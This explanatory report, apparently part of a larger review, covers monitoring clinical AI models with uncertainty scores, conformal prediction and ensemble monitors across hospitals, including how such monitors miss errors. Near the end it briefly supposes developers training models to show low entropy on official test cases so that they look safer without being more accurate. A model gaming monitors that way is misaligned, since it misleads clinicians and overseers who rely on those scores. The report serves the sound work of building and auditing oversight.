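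## Can a threshold set on one model or at one hospital be used at another?

A threshold from another model or hospital needs a local test before use, even if entropy ranks answers equally well in both settings. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* (Chen, Liu and Cheng, 2026), a review of Alzheimer's research, warns against assuming that one threshold works across settings. The new model may put its probabilities on a different scale. Doubling one model's logits, for example, changed the equivalent of a 0.5-nat cut-off to 0.22 nats. The new hospital's cases may be harder, so more of them exceed the threshold and go to clinicians. The model may also be wrong more often there, which leaves more errors among the released answers even if the monitor catches the same share of errors.

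### Two cut-offs in a brain-tumour study

In *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, Alshamlan (2026) tested fixed cut-offs on LLaVA-Med, a medical vision-language model fine-tuned with LoRA. The model sorted MRI slices into four classes: glioma, meningioma, pituitary tumour and no tumour. The software withheld a prediction if its top probability was below 0.6 or its entropy above 1.0.

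| | All images | Released | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 982 | 18 |
| Wrong | 34 | 22 | 12 |
| Error rate | 3.40% | 2.24% | 66.7% |

The rule withheld 18 predictions, for a coverage of 98.2%, and caught 35% of the errors. If all 18 had been wrong, the error rate among the remaining predictions would have been 1.63%.

Alshamlan picked the cut-offs by trial during development, and the surviving records don't show which images were used. If they were the test images, the results are too favourable. The records also lack the probabilities for individual images, so the AUROC of the underlying score could be anywhere from 0.351 to 0.996. The study used no images from outside the original collection.

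The entropy cut-off depends on the number of possible answers. With four classes, entropy can reach 1.39 nats, but on a yes-or-no question it can't exceed 0.69, so a cut-off of 1.0 would never flag anything. (The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm, but it must be natural. The lowest top probability was 0.386, which implies an entropy of at least 1.55 bits, and the highest reported entropy was 1.26.)

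Even with four classes, the entropy cut-off adds little to the confidence cut-off. A prediction with a top probability of at least 0.6 can have an entropy above 1.0 nat only if that probability is below about 0.67 and the rest is spread across all three other classes. Most of the 18 withheld predictions therefore probably fell below the confidence cut-off.

A higher error rate at another hospital would also change the result. Suppose the model were wrong on 15% of images there, and the rule still caught 35% of errors and withheld 0.6% of correct predictions. Coverage would fall only to 94.2%, but 10.3% of the released predictions would be wrong.

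### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects the scale of a model's probabilities. It divides every logit z by the same positive number T before the softmax:

pₖ = e^(zₖ/T) / Σ e^(zⱼ/T), summed over all options j.

A T above 1 spreads the probabilities out and raises the entropy, and a T below 1 does the opposite. To fit T, developers run the model on labelled cases held out from training and record the logits. They then choose the T that gives the lowest average −ln p for the correct answers, without changing the model's weights.

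Suppose a model answers 190 yes-or-no questions. The margin between its two logits is 4 for 100 questions and 2 for the other 90.

| | Margin of 4 | Margin of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80 of 100 | 60 of 90 |
| Confidence before scaling | 98.2% | 88.1% |
| Confidence with T = 2.89 | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| Entropy before scaling (nats) | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| Entropy with T = 2.89 (nats) | 0.50 | 0.64 |

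The average loss falls from 0.81 to 0.56, the lowest any T can reach, and confidence now matches accuracy in both groups. On yes-or-no questions, the ranking stays the same because dividing two margins by the same T leaves the larger one larger. Similarly, scaling lowered MedGemma's ECE on Spanish chest X-rays from 0.111 to 0.036 without reordering its answers.

The threshold has to change after scaling. A cut-off of 0.3 nats flags only the second group before scaling but both groups afterwards, so it would have to rise to 0.62 nats to keep flagging only the second.

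A single temperature can't correct both underconfidence and overconfidence. *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026) found that language models were underconfident when they extracted facts from structured drug labels and overconfident on free-text radiology reports. A temperature fitted on the drug labels would normally be below 1, which would make the overconfidence on radiology reports worse.

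### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction chooses a cut-off that comes with a statistical guarantee. It returns a set of plausible answers instead of a single one. Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, applied it to eye damage from diabetes, graded from 0 to 4. They used image classifiers, but the method works with any model that gives a probability for each answer. In its simplest form, the score of answer y for case x is:

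s(x, y) = 1 − p(y | x).

The software calculates this score for the correct answer in each of n labelled calibration cases and sorts the results. The cut-off q is the k-th smallest score, where:

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and α is the accepted miss rate.

For a new case, the set contains every answer with a score of at most q. The guarantee is:

P(the set contains the correct answer) ≥ 1 − α.

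Conformal papers call this probability coverage. To keep it apart from the share of cases a system answers, the term here is inclusion rate.

Hasan and colleagues had 366 calibration images. With α at 0.10, 367 × 0.9 is 330.3, which rounds up to a k of 331. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 367 places in the combined order. The chance that it is no higher than the 331st-lowest calibration score is therefore at least 331/367, or 90.2%. Without the added 1 in the formula, k would be 330 and the chance could be 89.9%, just short of the 90% target. With fewer than 19 calibration cases, a 95% target makes k larger than n, so every set has to contain all the possible answers.

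The argument assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. This assumption usually fails for patients from another hospital, because their scores may tend to be higher or lower.

Even when it holds, the guarantee doesn't limit the error rate among released answers. A monitor would normally release an answer only if it is the only one in its set. Suppose a yes-or-no task has an inclusion rate of 90%, and half the sets contain both answers. Those sets always include the correct answer, so the misses, which are 10% of all cases, fall in the other half, and 20% of the released answers are wrong.

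In *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy*, Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi (2026) use general-domain questions to set a conformal cut-off on a version of semantic entropy. They claim in the abstract to limit the error rate among accepted answers, but their theorem guarantees only that at least 1 − α of the correct answers are accepted. If a model is right 60% of the time and its entropy is unrelated to whether its answers are correct, a rule that accepts 90% of the correct answers also accepts 90% of the wrong ones, so 40% of the accepted answers are wrong.

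The reported results don't match the stated rule either. The share of accepted answers rose from 55% at an α of 0.05 to 89% at 0.20, whereas the rule as written would accept fewer answers as α grows. Error rates among accepted answers stayed below α, but this isn't evidence for the stated rule because the experiments apparently didn't use it.

### The guarantee at a new hospital

Hasan and colleagues calibrated on images from one Indian eye hospital and tested on images from another Indian clinic. With a 90% target, their EfficientNet-B0 classifier had an inclusion rate of 90.5% on new images from the hospital and 65.7% on images from the clinic. For severe disease at the clinic, the rate was only 30.2%. Severe cases made up about 5% of the training images and 18% of the clinic's images. A version that returns only neighbouring grades raised the rate for severe disease to 71.0%, still well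 below the target.

Medical language models can miss the target inclusion rate even when the hospital stays the same. Testoni and Calixto measured inclusion rates of 93.8% for DeepSeek-R1-70B and 85.5% for Llama-3.1-70B on exam questions with a 90% target.

Calibrating on many hospitals at once doesn't solve the problem, because an average can hide failures at individual sites. Inclusion rates of 97% at one hospital and 83% at another average 90% if the hospitals have equal numbers of patients. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) examines this effect in models that predict deaths in intensive care, using records from 82 hospitals. Setting separate cut-offs for patients with and without a particular measurement brought inclusion rates closer to the target across the pooled test hospitals. When each hospital was evaluated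 separately, the benefit shrank for all three types of model, and for one of them the separate cut-offs did worse than a single one.

### Reweighting and local recalibration

Weighted conformal prediction aims to restore the guarantee without new labels by giving more weight to the calibration cases that most resemble the new hospital's patients. *COMPASS* (2025), a method for measuring structures in medical images, estimates the weights with a classifier trained to distinguish cases from the original and new sources. If the classifier assigns a calibration case a probability r of coming from the new source, the case's weight is proportional to r / (1 − r), so a case with an r of 0.8 counts sixteen times as much as one with an r of 0.2. The guarantee holds only if the weights are exact and similar cases have the same correct answers in both places.

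In practice, weighting may not improve the inclusion rate at all. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* tested it on pancreatic cancer samples from another group of patients. The target was 95%, but the inclusion rate was 84.7% both with and without weights.

When only the mix of diagnoses has changed, a hospital can use its past records to find the local mix, then weight the calibration cases to match, as *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) recommends. This weighting wouldn't correct for a different camera or a different way of labelling disease.

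Recalibration with local labels works better, but it can send many more cases to clinicians. In *Noise-aware dynamic convolution for improved generalizability of retinal disease diagnosis*, Chutani and Yalavarthy (2026) tested a small image classifier on retinal scans. They trained and calibrated it on a multi-centre collection (UCSD) or a mixed collection (OCT-C8), then recalibrated it with labels from 10% of the patients in the new dataset. The target was 95%.

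| Training data → new data | Inclusion rate, original cut-off | Inclusion rate, local cut-off | Sets with one diagnosis, original | Sets with one diagnosis, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCSD → OCT-C8 | 91.9% | 95.2% | 96.8% | 91.7% |
| UCSD → Tehran hospital | 79.4% | 95.1% | 90.1% | 30.2% |
| OCT-C8 → Tehran hospital | 84.6% | 94.9% | 64.8% | 31.0% |

The UCSD and Tehran scans came from the same make of scanner, so the drop from the target to 79.4% must have other causes, such as different patients, scanning protocols or labelling. Recalibrating with local labels restored the inclusion rate in Tehran, but if the monitor released only sets with one diagnosis, its coverage would fall from 90% to 30%. Recalibration changes the cut-off but not the model, which was right on only 74% of the Tehran scans.

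The change in workload also depends on the model. In the study of drug labels and radiology reports, GPT-4.1 and Llama-4-Maverick extracted facts from the reports about equally well, but GPT-4.1 had to withhold far more facts to meet the same error limit.

A hospital that withholds high-entropy cases and applies conformal prediction to the rest should calibrate only on cases that passed the entropy filter. *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) shows that conformal prediction's coverage guarantee then holds for accepted cases, provided the accepted calibration cases are exchangeable with the new accepted cases.

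### How many local labels are enough?

A conformal cut-off fitted on a few cases can miss its target by chance. With a 90% target and 100 exchangeable calibration cases, the inclusion rate a hospital gets will usually be between 84% and 95%. With 1,000 cases, the range narrows to 88–92%. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* recalibrated on 1,000 blood-cell images from a new source and measured 90.2% for a 90% target and 94.6% for a 95% target. Chance could explain the 0.4-point shortfall from the 95% target.

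Clinicians are more likely to care about the error rate among released answers. Some methods choose a threshold that keeps this rate below a limit with high probability. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) credits Geifman and El-Yaniv with extending this approach to deep neural networks in 2017. A hospital can also test an existing threshold by checking a random sample of released answers, as long as it didn't use the same cases to set the threshold.

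Suppose the limit on the error rate is 5%. If the true rate were exactly 5%, the chance of seeing no errors in n answers would be 0.95ⁿ, which drops below 5% when n exceeds ln 0.05 / ln 0.95, or 58.4. If a hospital checks 59 released answers and finds no errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is therefore just below 5%. With one error, it would need to check 93 answers to get the bound below 5%.

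A good monitor will often fail this short test. Among the chest X-ray answers that remained after the monitor withheld the most uncertain fifth, 3.3% were wrong. At that rate, the chance of finding no errors in 59 answers is only 14%. For an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below 5%, with a one-sided 5% test and the normal approximation, the number of answers needed is:

n = [1.645 √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 √(0.033 × 0.967)]² / (0.05 − 0.033)² = 896.

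The monitor would pass with up to 34 errors in those 896 answers. The number of answers needed depends heavily on how far the true error rate is below the limit.

| True error rate among released answers | Released answers to check |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 120 |
| 2% | about 250 |
| 3.3% | about 900 |
| 4% | about 2,700 |

Collecting and checking 900 answers is a lot of work for a small hospital. If the model handles 20 cases a day and the monitor releases 80% of them, collecting the sample takes 56 working days. At five minutes per case, checking it takes one clinician about 75 hours. A new model or a new task would require another sample. The hospital could first rule out a larger failure, since it takes only about 90 answers to show that a true rate of 3.3% is below 10%.

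Performance on rare conditions is harder to test. If 5% of released cases involve severe disease, a hospital needs about 1,180 released cases to collect 59 severe ones. It can then show an error rate below 5% on severe cases only if the model gets all 59 right. Several images from one patient provide less information than the same number from different patients, so these counts should be of patients, not images.

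### A fixed entropy value or a fixed share of cases

A hospital can flag a fixed share of cases, such as the most uncertain 20%, instead of every case above a fixed entropy value. The software compares each new case's entropy with those of recent cases, so the threshold rises and falls with them. This keeps the workload steady and, on yes-or-no questions, removes the problem of entropies being on different scales. However, flagging a fixed share hides a different kind of deterioration than using a fixed entropy value does.

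| What changes | Fixed entropy value | Fixed share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| The model becomes more confident but no more accurate | Fewer flags and more released errors, which can look like an improvement | Same number of flags |
| Cases become harder and entropy rises | More flags and a heavier workload | Same number of flags, with more released errors |
| The model makes new errors with low entropy | Little change in flags, with more released errors | Same number of flags, with more released errors |

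Reviewing the same share of scans in two places can leave very different error rates among the unreviewed scans. In the retinal study, the quarter of scans with the highest entropy contained 79.8% of the errors made by the OCT-C8-trained classifier in the UCSD data, but only 48.0% of its errors in the Tehran data. Given the classifier's accuracy in each dataset, these figures imply error rates among the remaining scans of about 1.9% in the UCSD data and 17% in the Tehran data.

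Keeping the original conformal cut-off would have given some warning, since the share of scans without a single diagnosis was 10% in the UCSD data and 35% in Tehran. The warning was weaker for the classifier trained on UCSD data. Between OCT-C8 and Tehran, its accuracy fell from 92% to 74%, but this share rose only from 3% to 10%.

A rise in the share of cases withheld can warn that the data have changed, but its size is a poor guide to the safety of the released answers. *The dashboard says “perfect”*, a study of attacks on computer networks, tested a conformal rule that withheld about 10% of cases on familiar data. On data from another year, the same rule withheld 84% of cases in one test, with 98% accuracy on those it accepted, and 54% in another, with 42% accuracy. A rule that always flagged 10% would have hidden both changes. A hospital that prefers to flag a fixed share can keep the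 warning by also counting how many cases exceed the original entropy threshold.

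## What could hospitals, developers and regulators share in a monitoring system?

Hospitals could share a score formula, a log format, a set of test cases and the rules for raising an alarm, but each would still need its own thresholds and labelled errors. Suppose three hospitals send scores to one service. One uses OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to answer questions about patient notes, another runs a fine-tuned Llama model on its own computers, and the third uses a commercial tool that detects bleeding on head CT scans. The service receives a score for each answer and the model's name and version, but no patient records. For a sample of cases, the hospitals also report whether the answer was right.

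| Part | What the hospitals can share | What each hospital must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Formula, logarithm base, grouping rule, number of samples | The prompt and settings its clinicians use |
| Logs | The list of fields | Patient text, which stays on site |
| Test cases | One sealed set that every site runs | Recent cases of its own |
| Error labels | The definition of an error | The labels |
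| Thresholds | The method for choosing them | The values, for each model and department |
| Alarms | The statistical rule | The normal range, and someone to respond |

Using the same formula doesn't make scores comparable between tasks. Dividing entropy by its maximum, ln K for K options, puts every score on a scale from 0 to 1. But if a model splits its probability 70 to 30 between two answers, the score is 0.88 on a yes-or-no question and 0.44 on a question with four options. The service could use such a score to track one model on one task, but not to rank the hospitals.

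Shared test cases help explain why a monitor's scores change. If every site runs the same 200 cases each week, a shift in their scores can't come from the patients, so it must come from the model, the prompt or the software. If only the live cases shift, the patients, the scanners or the way clinicians use the tool have probably changed. The shared cases have to stay unpublished, since a later model might train on them. They also can't replace local cases, because results on the American chest X-rays gave no sign that entropy would stop ranking the fully fine-tuned MedGemma's errors on Spanish ones.

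Error labels cost the most to produce, and some researchers want language models to produce them. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) describes such a system for an AI triage tool, and *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT* (2025) recommends the approach as a scalable way to check AI tools that detect bleeding in the skull. When errors are rare, even a few labelling mistakes can distort the measured error rate. If 3.3% of released answers are wrong and the labelling model misjudges 2% of both the right and the wrong answers, the measured error rate is 5.2%, so a monitor that meets a 5% limit would appear to fail it.

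### Which models still return probabilities

A probe needs hidden states, so only the hospital with its own Llama model could use one. Entropy from a single pass needs token probabilities (returned as logarithms, or logprobs), and the newest closed models offer less access to these than earlier ones did.

OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, supports neither logprobs nor a custom temperature. For older OpenAI models, the details come from user posts on the company's developer forum. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message that rules out logprobs for reasoning models. *GPT-5.1/5.2* reports that those two models return logprobs with reasoning switched off, but return an empty list if the developer also requires a fixed output format. This is inconvenient for hospitals, which often want a fixed format so that other software can read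 the answer. A request in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* obtained the 20 most likely tokens from GPT-4.1 nano, which is more than enough to cover the answer letters of a multiple-choice question.

Google introduced logprobs for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025. *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) explained that they let developers see the probability of the chosen token and of its main alternatives. Google withdrew logprobs with Gemini 3. *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* (J_Kvt) reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them but Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not, and a reply on Google's forum confirmed that the removal was intended for all 3.X models. Logprobs were already unavailable for Anthropic's Claude in 2025, so Bentegeac and colleagues had to omit it from their exam study.

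The withdrawal was abrupt for some users. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, one developer describes requests for the top five tokens that worked until one day they returned an error. A monitor built on those requests would have stopped producing scores that day. The software should therefore send a case to a clinician whenever the score is missing, rather than treat the missing score as low.

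Medical devices can output even less information. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* describes two versions of a Siemens Healthineers program that detects bleeding on head CT. The earlier version shows only "suspected bleeding" or "processing completed", so a hospital using it has no entropy values to share. A later prototype adds a confidence score.

### The price of sampling

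If a hospital can't access a language model's probabilities, it can sample several answers and calculate discrete semantic entropy. GPT-6.1 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. With 3,000 tokens of patient notes and a 500-token answer, one response costs 1.1 cents and ten more cost 11 cents. For 200,000 questions a year, the extra samples would add $22,000 to a bill of $2,200. If the model also writes 2,500 tokens of reasoning for each response, the extra samples would cost $72,000. Caching the notes would reduce the input cost, but output makes up most of the bill for long responses.

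Money may be less of an obstacle than control over the model's settings. Researchers usually report semantic entropy at a stated temperature, but a hospital using GPT-6 Astra can't choose the temperature. It can still draw ten answers, but a published threshold may not apply to those answers.

A cheaper option is to have another model check the main model's answer. OpenAI's Decisions API, which runs on GPT-6 Luna, returns a probability between 0 and 1 for a yes-or-no question about a text or image. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI Decisions API* gives the example of a damaged product that scores 0.92. The developer's software can send the product for manual review if the score exceeds a set threshold. A hospital could submit the patient notes with the main model's answer and ask whether the notes support it. At about €0.09 per million input tokens, with no charge for output, 200,000 checks of 3,500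 tokens each would cost about €63.

The probability would come from Luna and would not take the main model's uncertainty into account. That isn't necessarily a weakness, since Srey and colleagues found that signals from a small second model detected false claims about as well as signals from the model that wrote them. But nobody should read a score of 0.92 as a 92% chance of being right until Luna's scores have been compared with labelled clinical cases.

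### When a model changes under the same name

A stored baseline, such as last month's average entropy, describes one version of a model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026 and, three days later, fixed a bug that had degraded their understanding of images. It kept the model names the same and advised developers who use images to rerun their evaluations. A radiology department that had collected its baseline in those three days would have compared every later case with a baseline from a faulty model.

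In this case OpenAI published a notice. Without one, the hospital would see only that the scores had changed, and it might blame its patients or scanners. The sealed test cases would reveal the real cause if the service ran them often enough. Three hospitals with the same model could also compare when their scores changed, because a change at all three on the same day is unlikely to come from their patients.

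Choosing a fixed version reduces the problem. OpenAI's list of models includes a dated version of GPT-5.5 but only undated names for GPT-6. The name "chat-latest" is the riskiest choice because OpenAI regularly changes the model behind it and recommends other models for production.

Even a fixed model version is eventually shut down. OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 11 December for GPT-5. Bentegeac and colleagues' exam study tested three OpenAI models, and two of them are among these, so the thresholds for those two would now be useless even to a hospital with identical patients. A hospital should run the old and new models side by side before a shutdown, because it can't make the comparison afterwards.

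### An ensemble that needs no access

*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2025) describes a way to avoid the access problem by monitoring a product from outside. The Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM), developed at Stanford, consists of five image classifiers that do the same task as the product, which is to decide whether a head CT shows bleeding inside the skull. EMM counts how many of the five agree with the product's answer, so it needs no probabilities from the product and no correct answers for new cases.

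The team trained the classifiers on up to 18,370 public CT studies and tested them on 2,919 from Stanford. They monitored two detectors: a commercial product cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and an open-source model that came second in a 2019 competition. Results were similar for both. The classifiers differed between the two tests because the team retrained the open-source detector on half of the public data and kept the other half for its monitor. The study is therefore evidence that the design works with both detectors, but not that a monitor fitted to one would work on the other.

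The next table groups the commercial product's results, calculated from the published counts. (The paper labels these counts "ICH positive" and "negative", for intracranial haemorrhage. They match its totals only if the labels refer to the product's answers.)

| Product's answer | Agreement of the five classifiers | Scans | Product wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding | All five agree | 653 | 21 (3%) |
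| Bleeding | At least one disagrees | 190 | 39 (21%) |
| No bleeding | All five agree | 964 | 117 (12%) |
| No bleeding | At least one disagrees | 1,112 | 415 (37%) |

Disagreement flagged 454 of the 592 errors (77%), but it also flagged 848 correct answers. The product missed 532 of the 1,315 scans with bleeding, and in 117 of those cases all five classifiers made the same mistake. These were mostly very small bleeds or scans that were easy to misread.

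Fang and colleagues used stricter rules to flag a case. If the product reported bleeding, the monitor flagged the answer when at most two of the five classifiers agreed with it. If the product reported no bleeding, the monitor flagged the answer only when all five disagreed with it. The team then estimated the benefit at three levels of prevalence, the share of patients who have bleeding.

| Prevalence | Accuracy gain, "bleeding" | False alarms | Accuracy gain, "no bleeding" | False alarms |
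|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

The gains are upper limits because they assume that radiologists correct every flagged error. They are also relative to the product's own accuracy, so at 5% prevalence, the 38% gain would raise the share of "bleeding" reports that are correct from about 46% to 63%. For "no bleeding" reports, the same monitor would mostly waste radiologists' time. The paper describes no separate set of scans for choosing the rules, so the gains could be smaller on new patients.

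Prevalence differs this way even within one hospital. At Stanford, about 35% of inpatient scans showed bleeding, compared with 9% of outpatient scans and 7% of emergency scans. When the models in the ensemble all agreed on "no bleeding", they were wrong 12% of the time in the test data, where 45% of scans showed bleeding. At 5% prevalence, the same counts imply an error rate of 0.9%. The departments could share the ensemble, but they would have to interpret its score according to their own prevalence.

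Building an ensemble takes labelled scans for each new task. Four or five classifiers were enough, and performance improved little beyond about 10,000 training studies. Most hospitals could not build an ensemble on that scale alone, but a group could pay for it once.

### Tracking a department over time

A score that is too weak to flag single cases can still track a department, as long as its average moves when accuracy does.

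Chutani and Yalavarthy's retinal study gives an idea of how quickly such an alarm could work. When their UCSD-trained classifier moved from the OCT-C8 collection to the Tehran scans, its accuracy dropped and the share of scans without a single diagnosis rose from 3% to 10%. If a department checked every batch of 100 scans and raised an alarm at eight or more without a single diagnosis, a true share of 3% would cause a false alarm in about one batch in 95. At a true share of 10%, the first batch would have a 79% chance of raising the alarm. A real decline would probably be gradual and harder to catch than a switch between two collections.

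False alarms add up when one service monitors many departments. With 50 departments each sending one batch a week, there would be a false alarm about every two weeks on average. Requiring two alarms in a row would cut this to about one every three years, but it would also lower the chance of detecting the Tehran change within two weeks to 63%.

An average can also barely change while errors rise. Fang and colleagues propose tracking their ensemble's agreement by day, week or month to detect drift, but don't test this. Judging by their counts, it would miss a rise in the prevalence of bleeding. All five classifiers agreed with the product on 57% of scans with bleeding and 54% of scans without. If prevalence rose from 5% to 30%, and the models behaved the same way on each kind of scan, the share with full agreement would rise by less than one percentage point. The product's error rate would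 rise from 5.6% to 14.8%, because it misses bleeding far more often than it reports bleeding that isn't there. To detect this change, the department would also have to track the share of "bleeding" reports.

### What the rules ask for

Radiology accounts for about 76% of the AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025, according to *Operationalizing Real Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, a Stanford HAI policy brief by the team that developed the ensemble. The brief warns that many of these devices run with little monitoring. The FDA has proposed overseeing devices throughout their whole life, including their performance after release. In September 2025 it asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use and detect drift. The request doesn't require monitoring, though the FDA can set conditions for individual devices.

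The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use. The hospital must monitor the system's operation and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. These duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the EU had moved the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

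In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, published voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI. The guidance comes closest to asking for local validation, because it advises hospitals to check that a tool suits their own patients and to keep monitoring its quality. The AI Act instead asks developers to use data that reflect the setting where the system will run. The guidance also encourages confidential reporting of safety events, and a shared service could collect these reports.

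None of these texts prescribes entropy or any other uncertainty score. A hospital could meet the guidance with regular audits and no monitor. If it installed an entropy monitor but never checked the released answers, it would still fall short.

### For and against a common standard

The main argument for a standard is that sites can combine their scores only if they all use the same logarithm base, temperature and grouping rule. Developers could help by giving every model version a dated name, announcing changes before they take effect and returning the probability of each answer on a fixed list. Regulators could hold the sealed test cases, since they don't sell a model that would benefit from them.

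Small hospitals would gain the most from pooling, because they see too few errors to learn much alone. Pooling works best when sites run the same model on the same task. The service would still have to report each site's results separately, because an average can hide one hospital's failure.

A standard that requires one particular score could become outdated. If regulators had required token entropy in 2025, hospitals using Gemini 3 or GPT-6 Astra could not have complied. Developers might also train their models to produce low entropy on the official test cases, making them look safer without making them more accurate. It seems better to standardise what hospitals record and how they test a monitor, and to leave the choice of monitor open.

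The most serious objection to a shared monitor is that it would miss the same errors at every site. If every hospital with the commercial CT product used the Stanford ensemble, about 22% of the bleeds the product missed could go unflagged everywhere because the ensemble unanimously agreed with the product. Two independent monitors that each overlooked 22% would together overlook about 5%. In practice, their misses would overlap more, because a bleed that is hard to see is hard for every classifier, and developers often train on the same public data. Entropy monitors would similarly overlook the chest X-ray models' confident answers that stayed the same without the image.

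Random checks of released cases can find such errors because they don't depend on the score. At 5% prevalence, a reviewer would need to check about 340 unanimous "no bleeding" scans for a 95% chance of finding at least one missed bleed. Ten hospitals using the same product could check 34 scans each.
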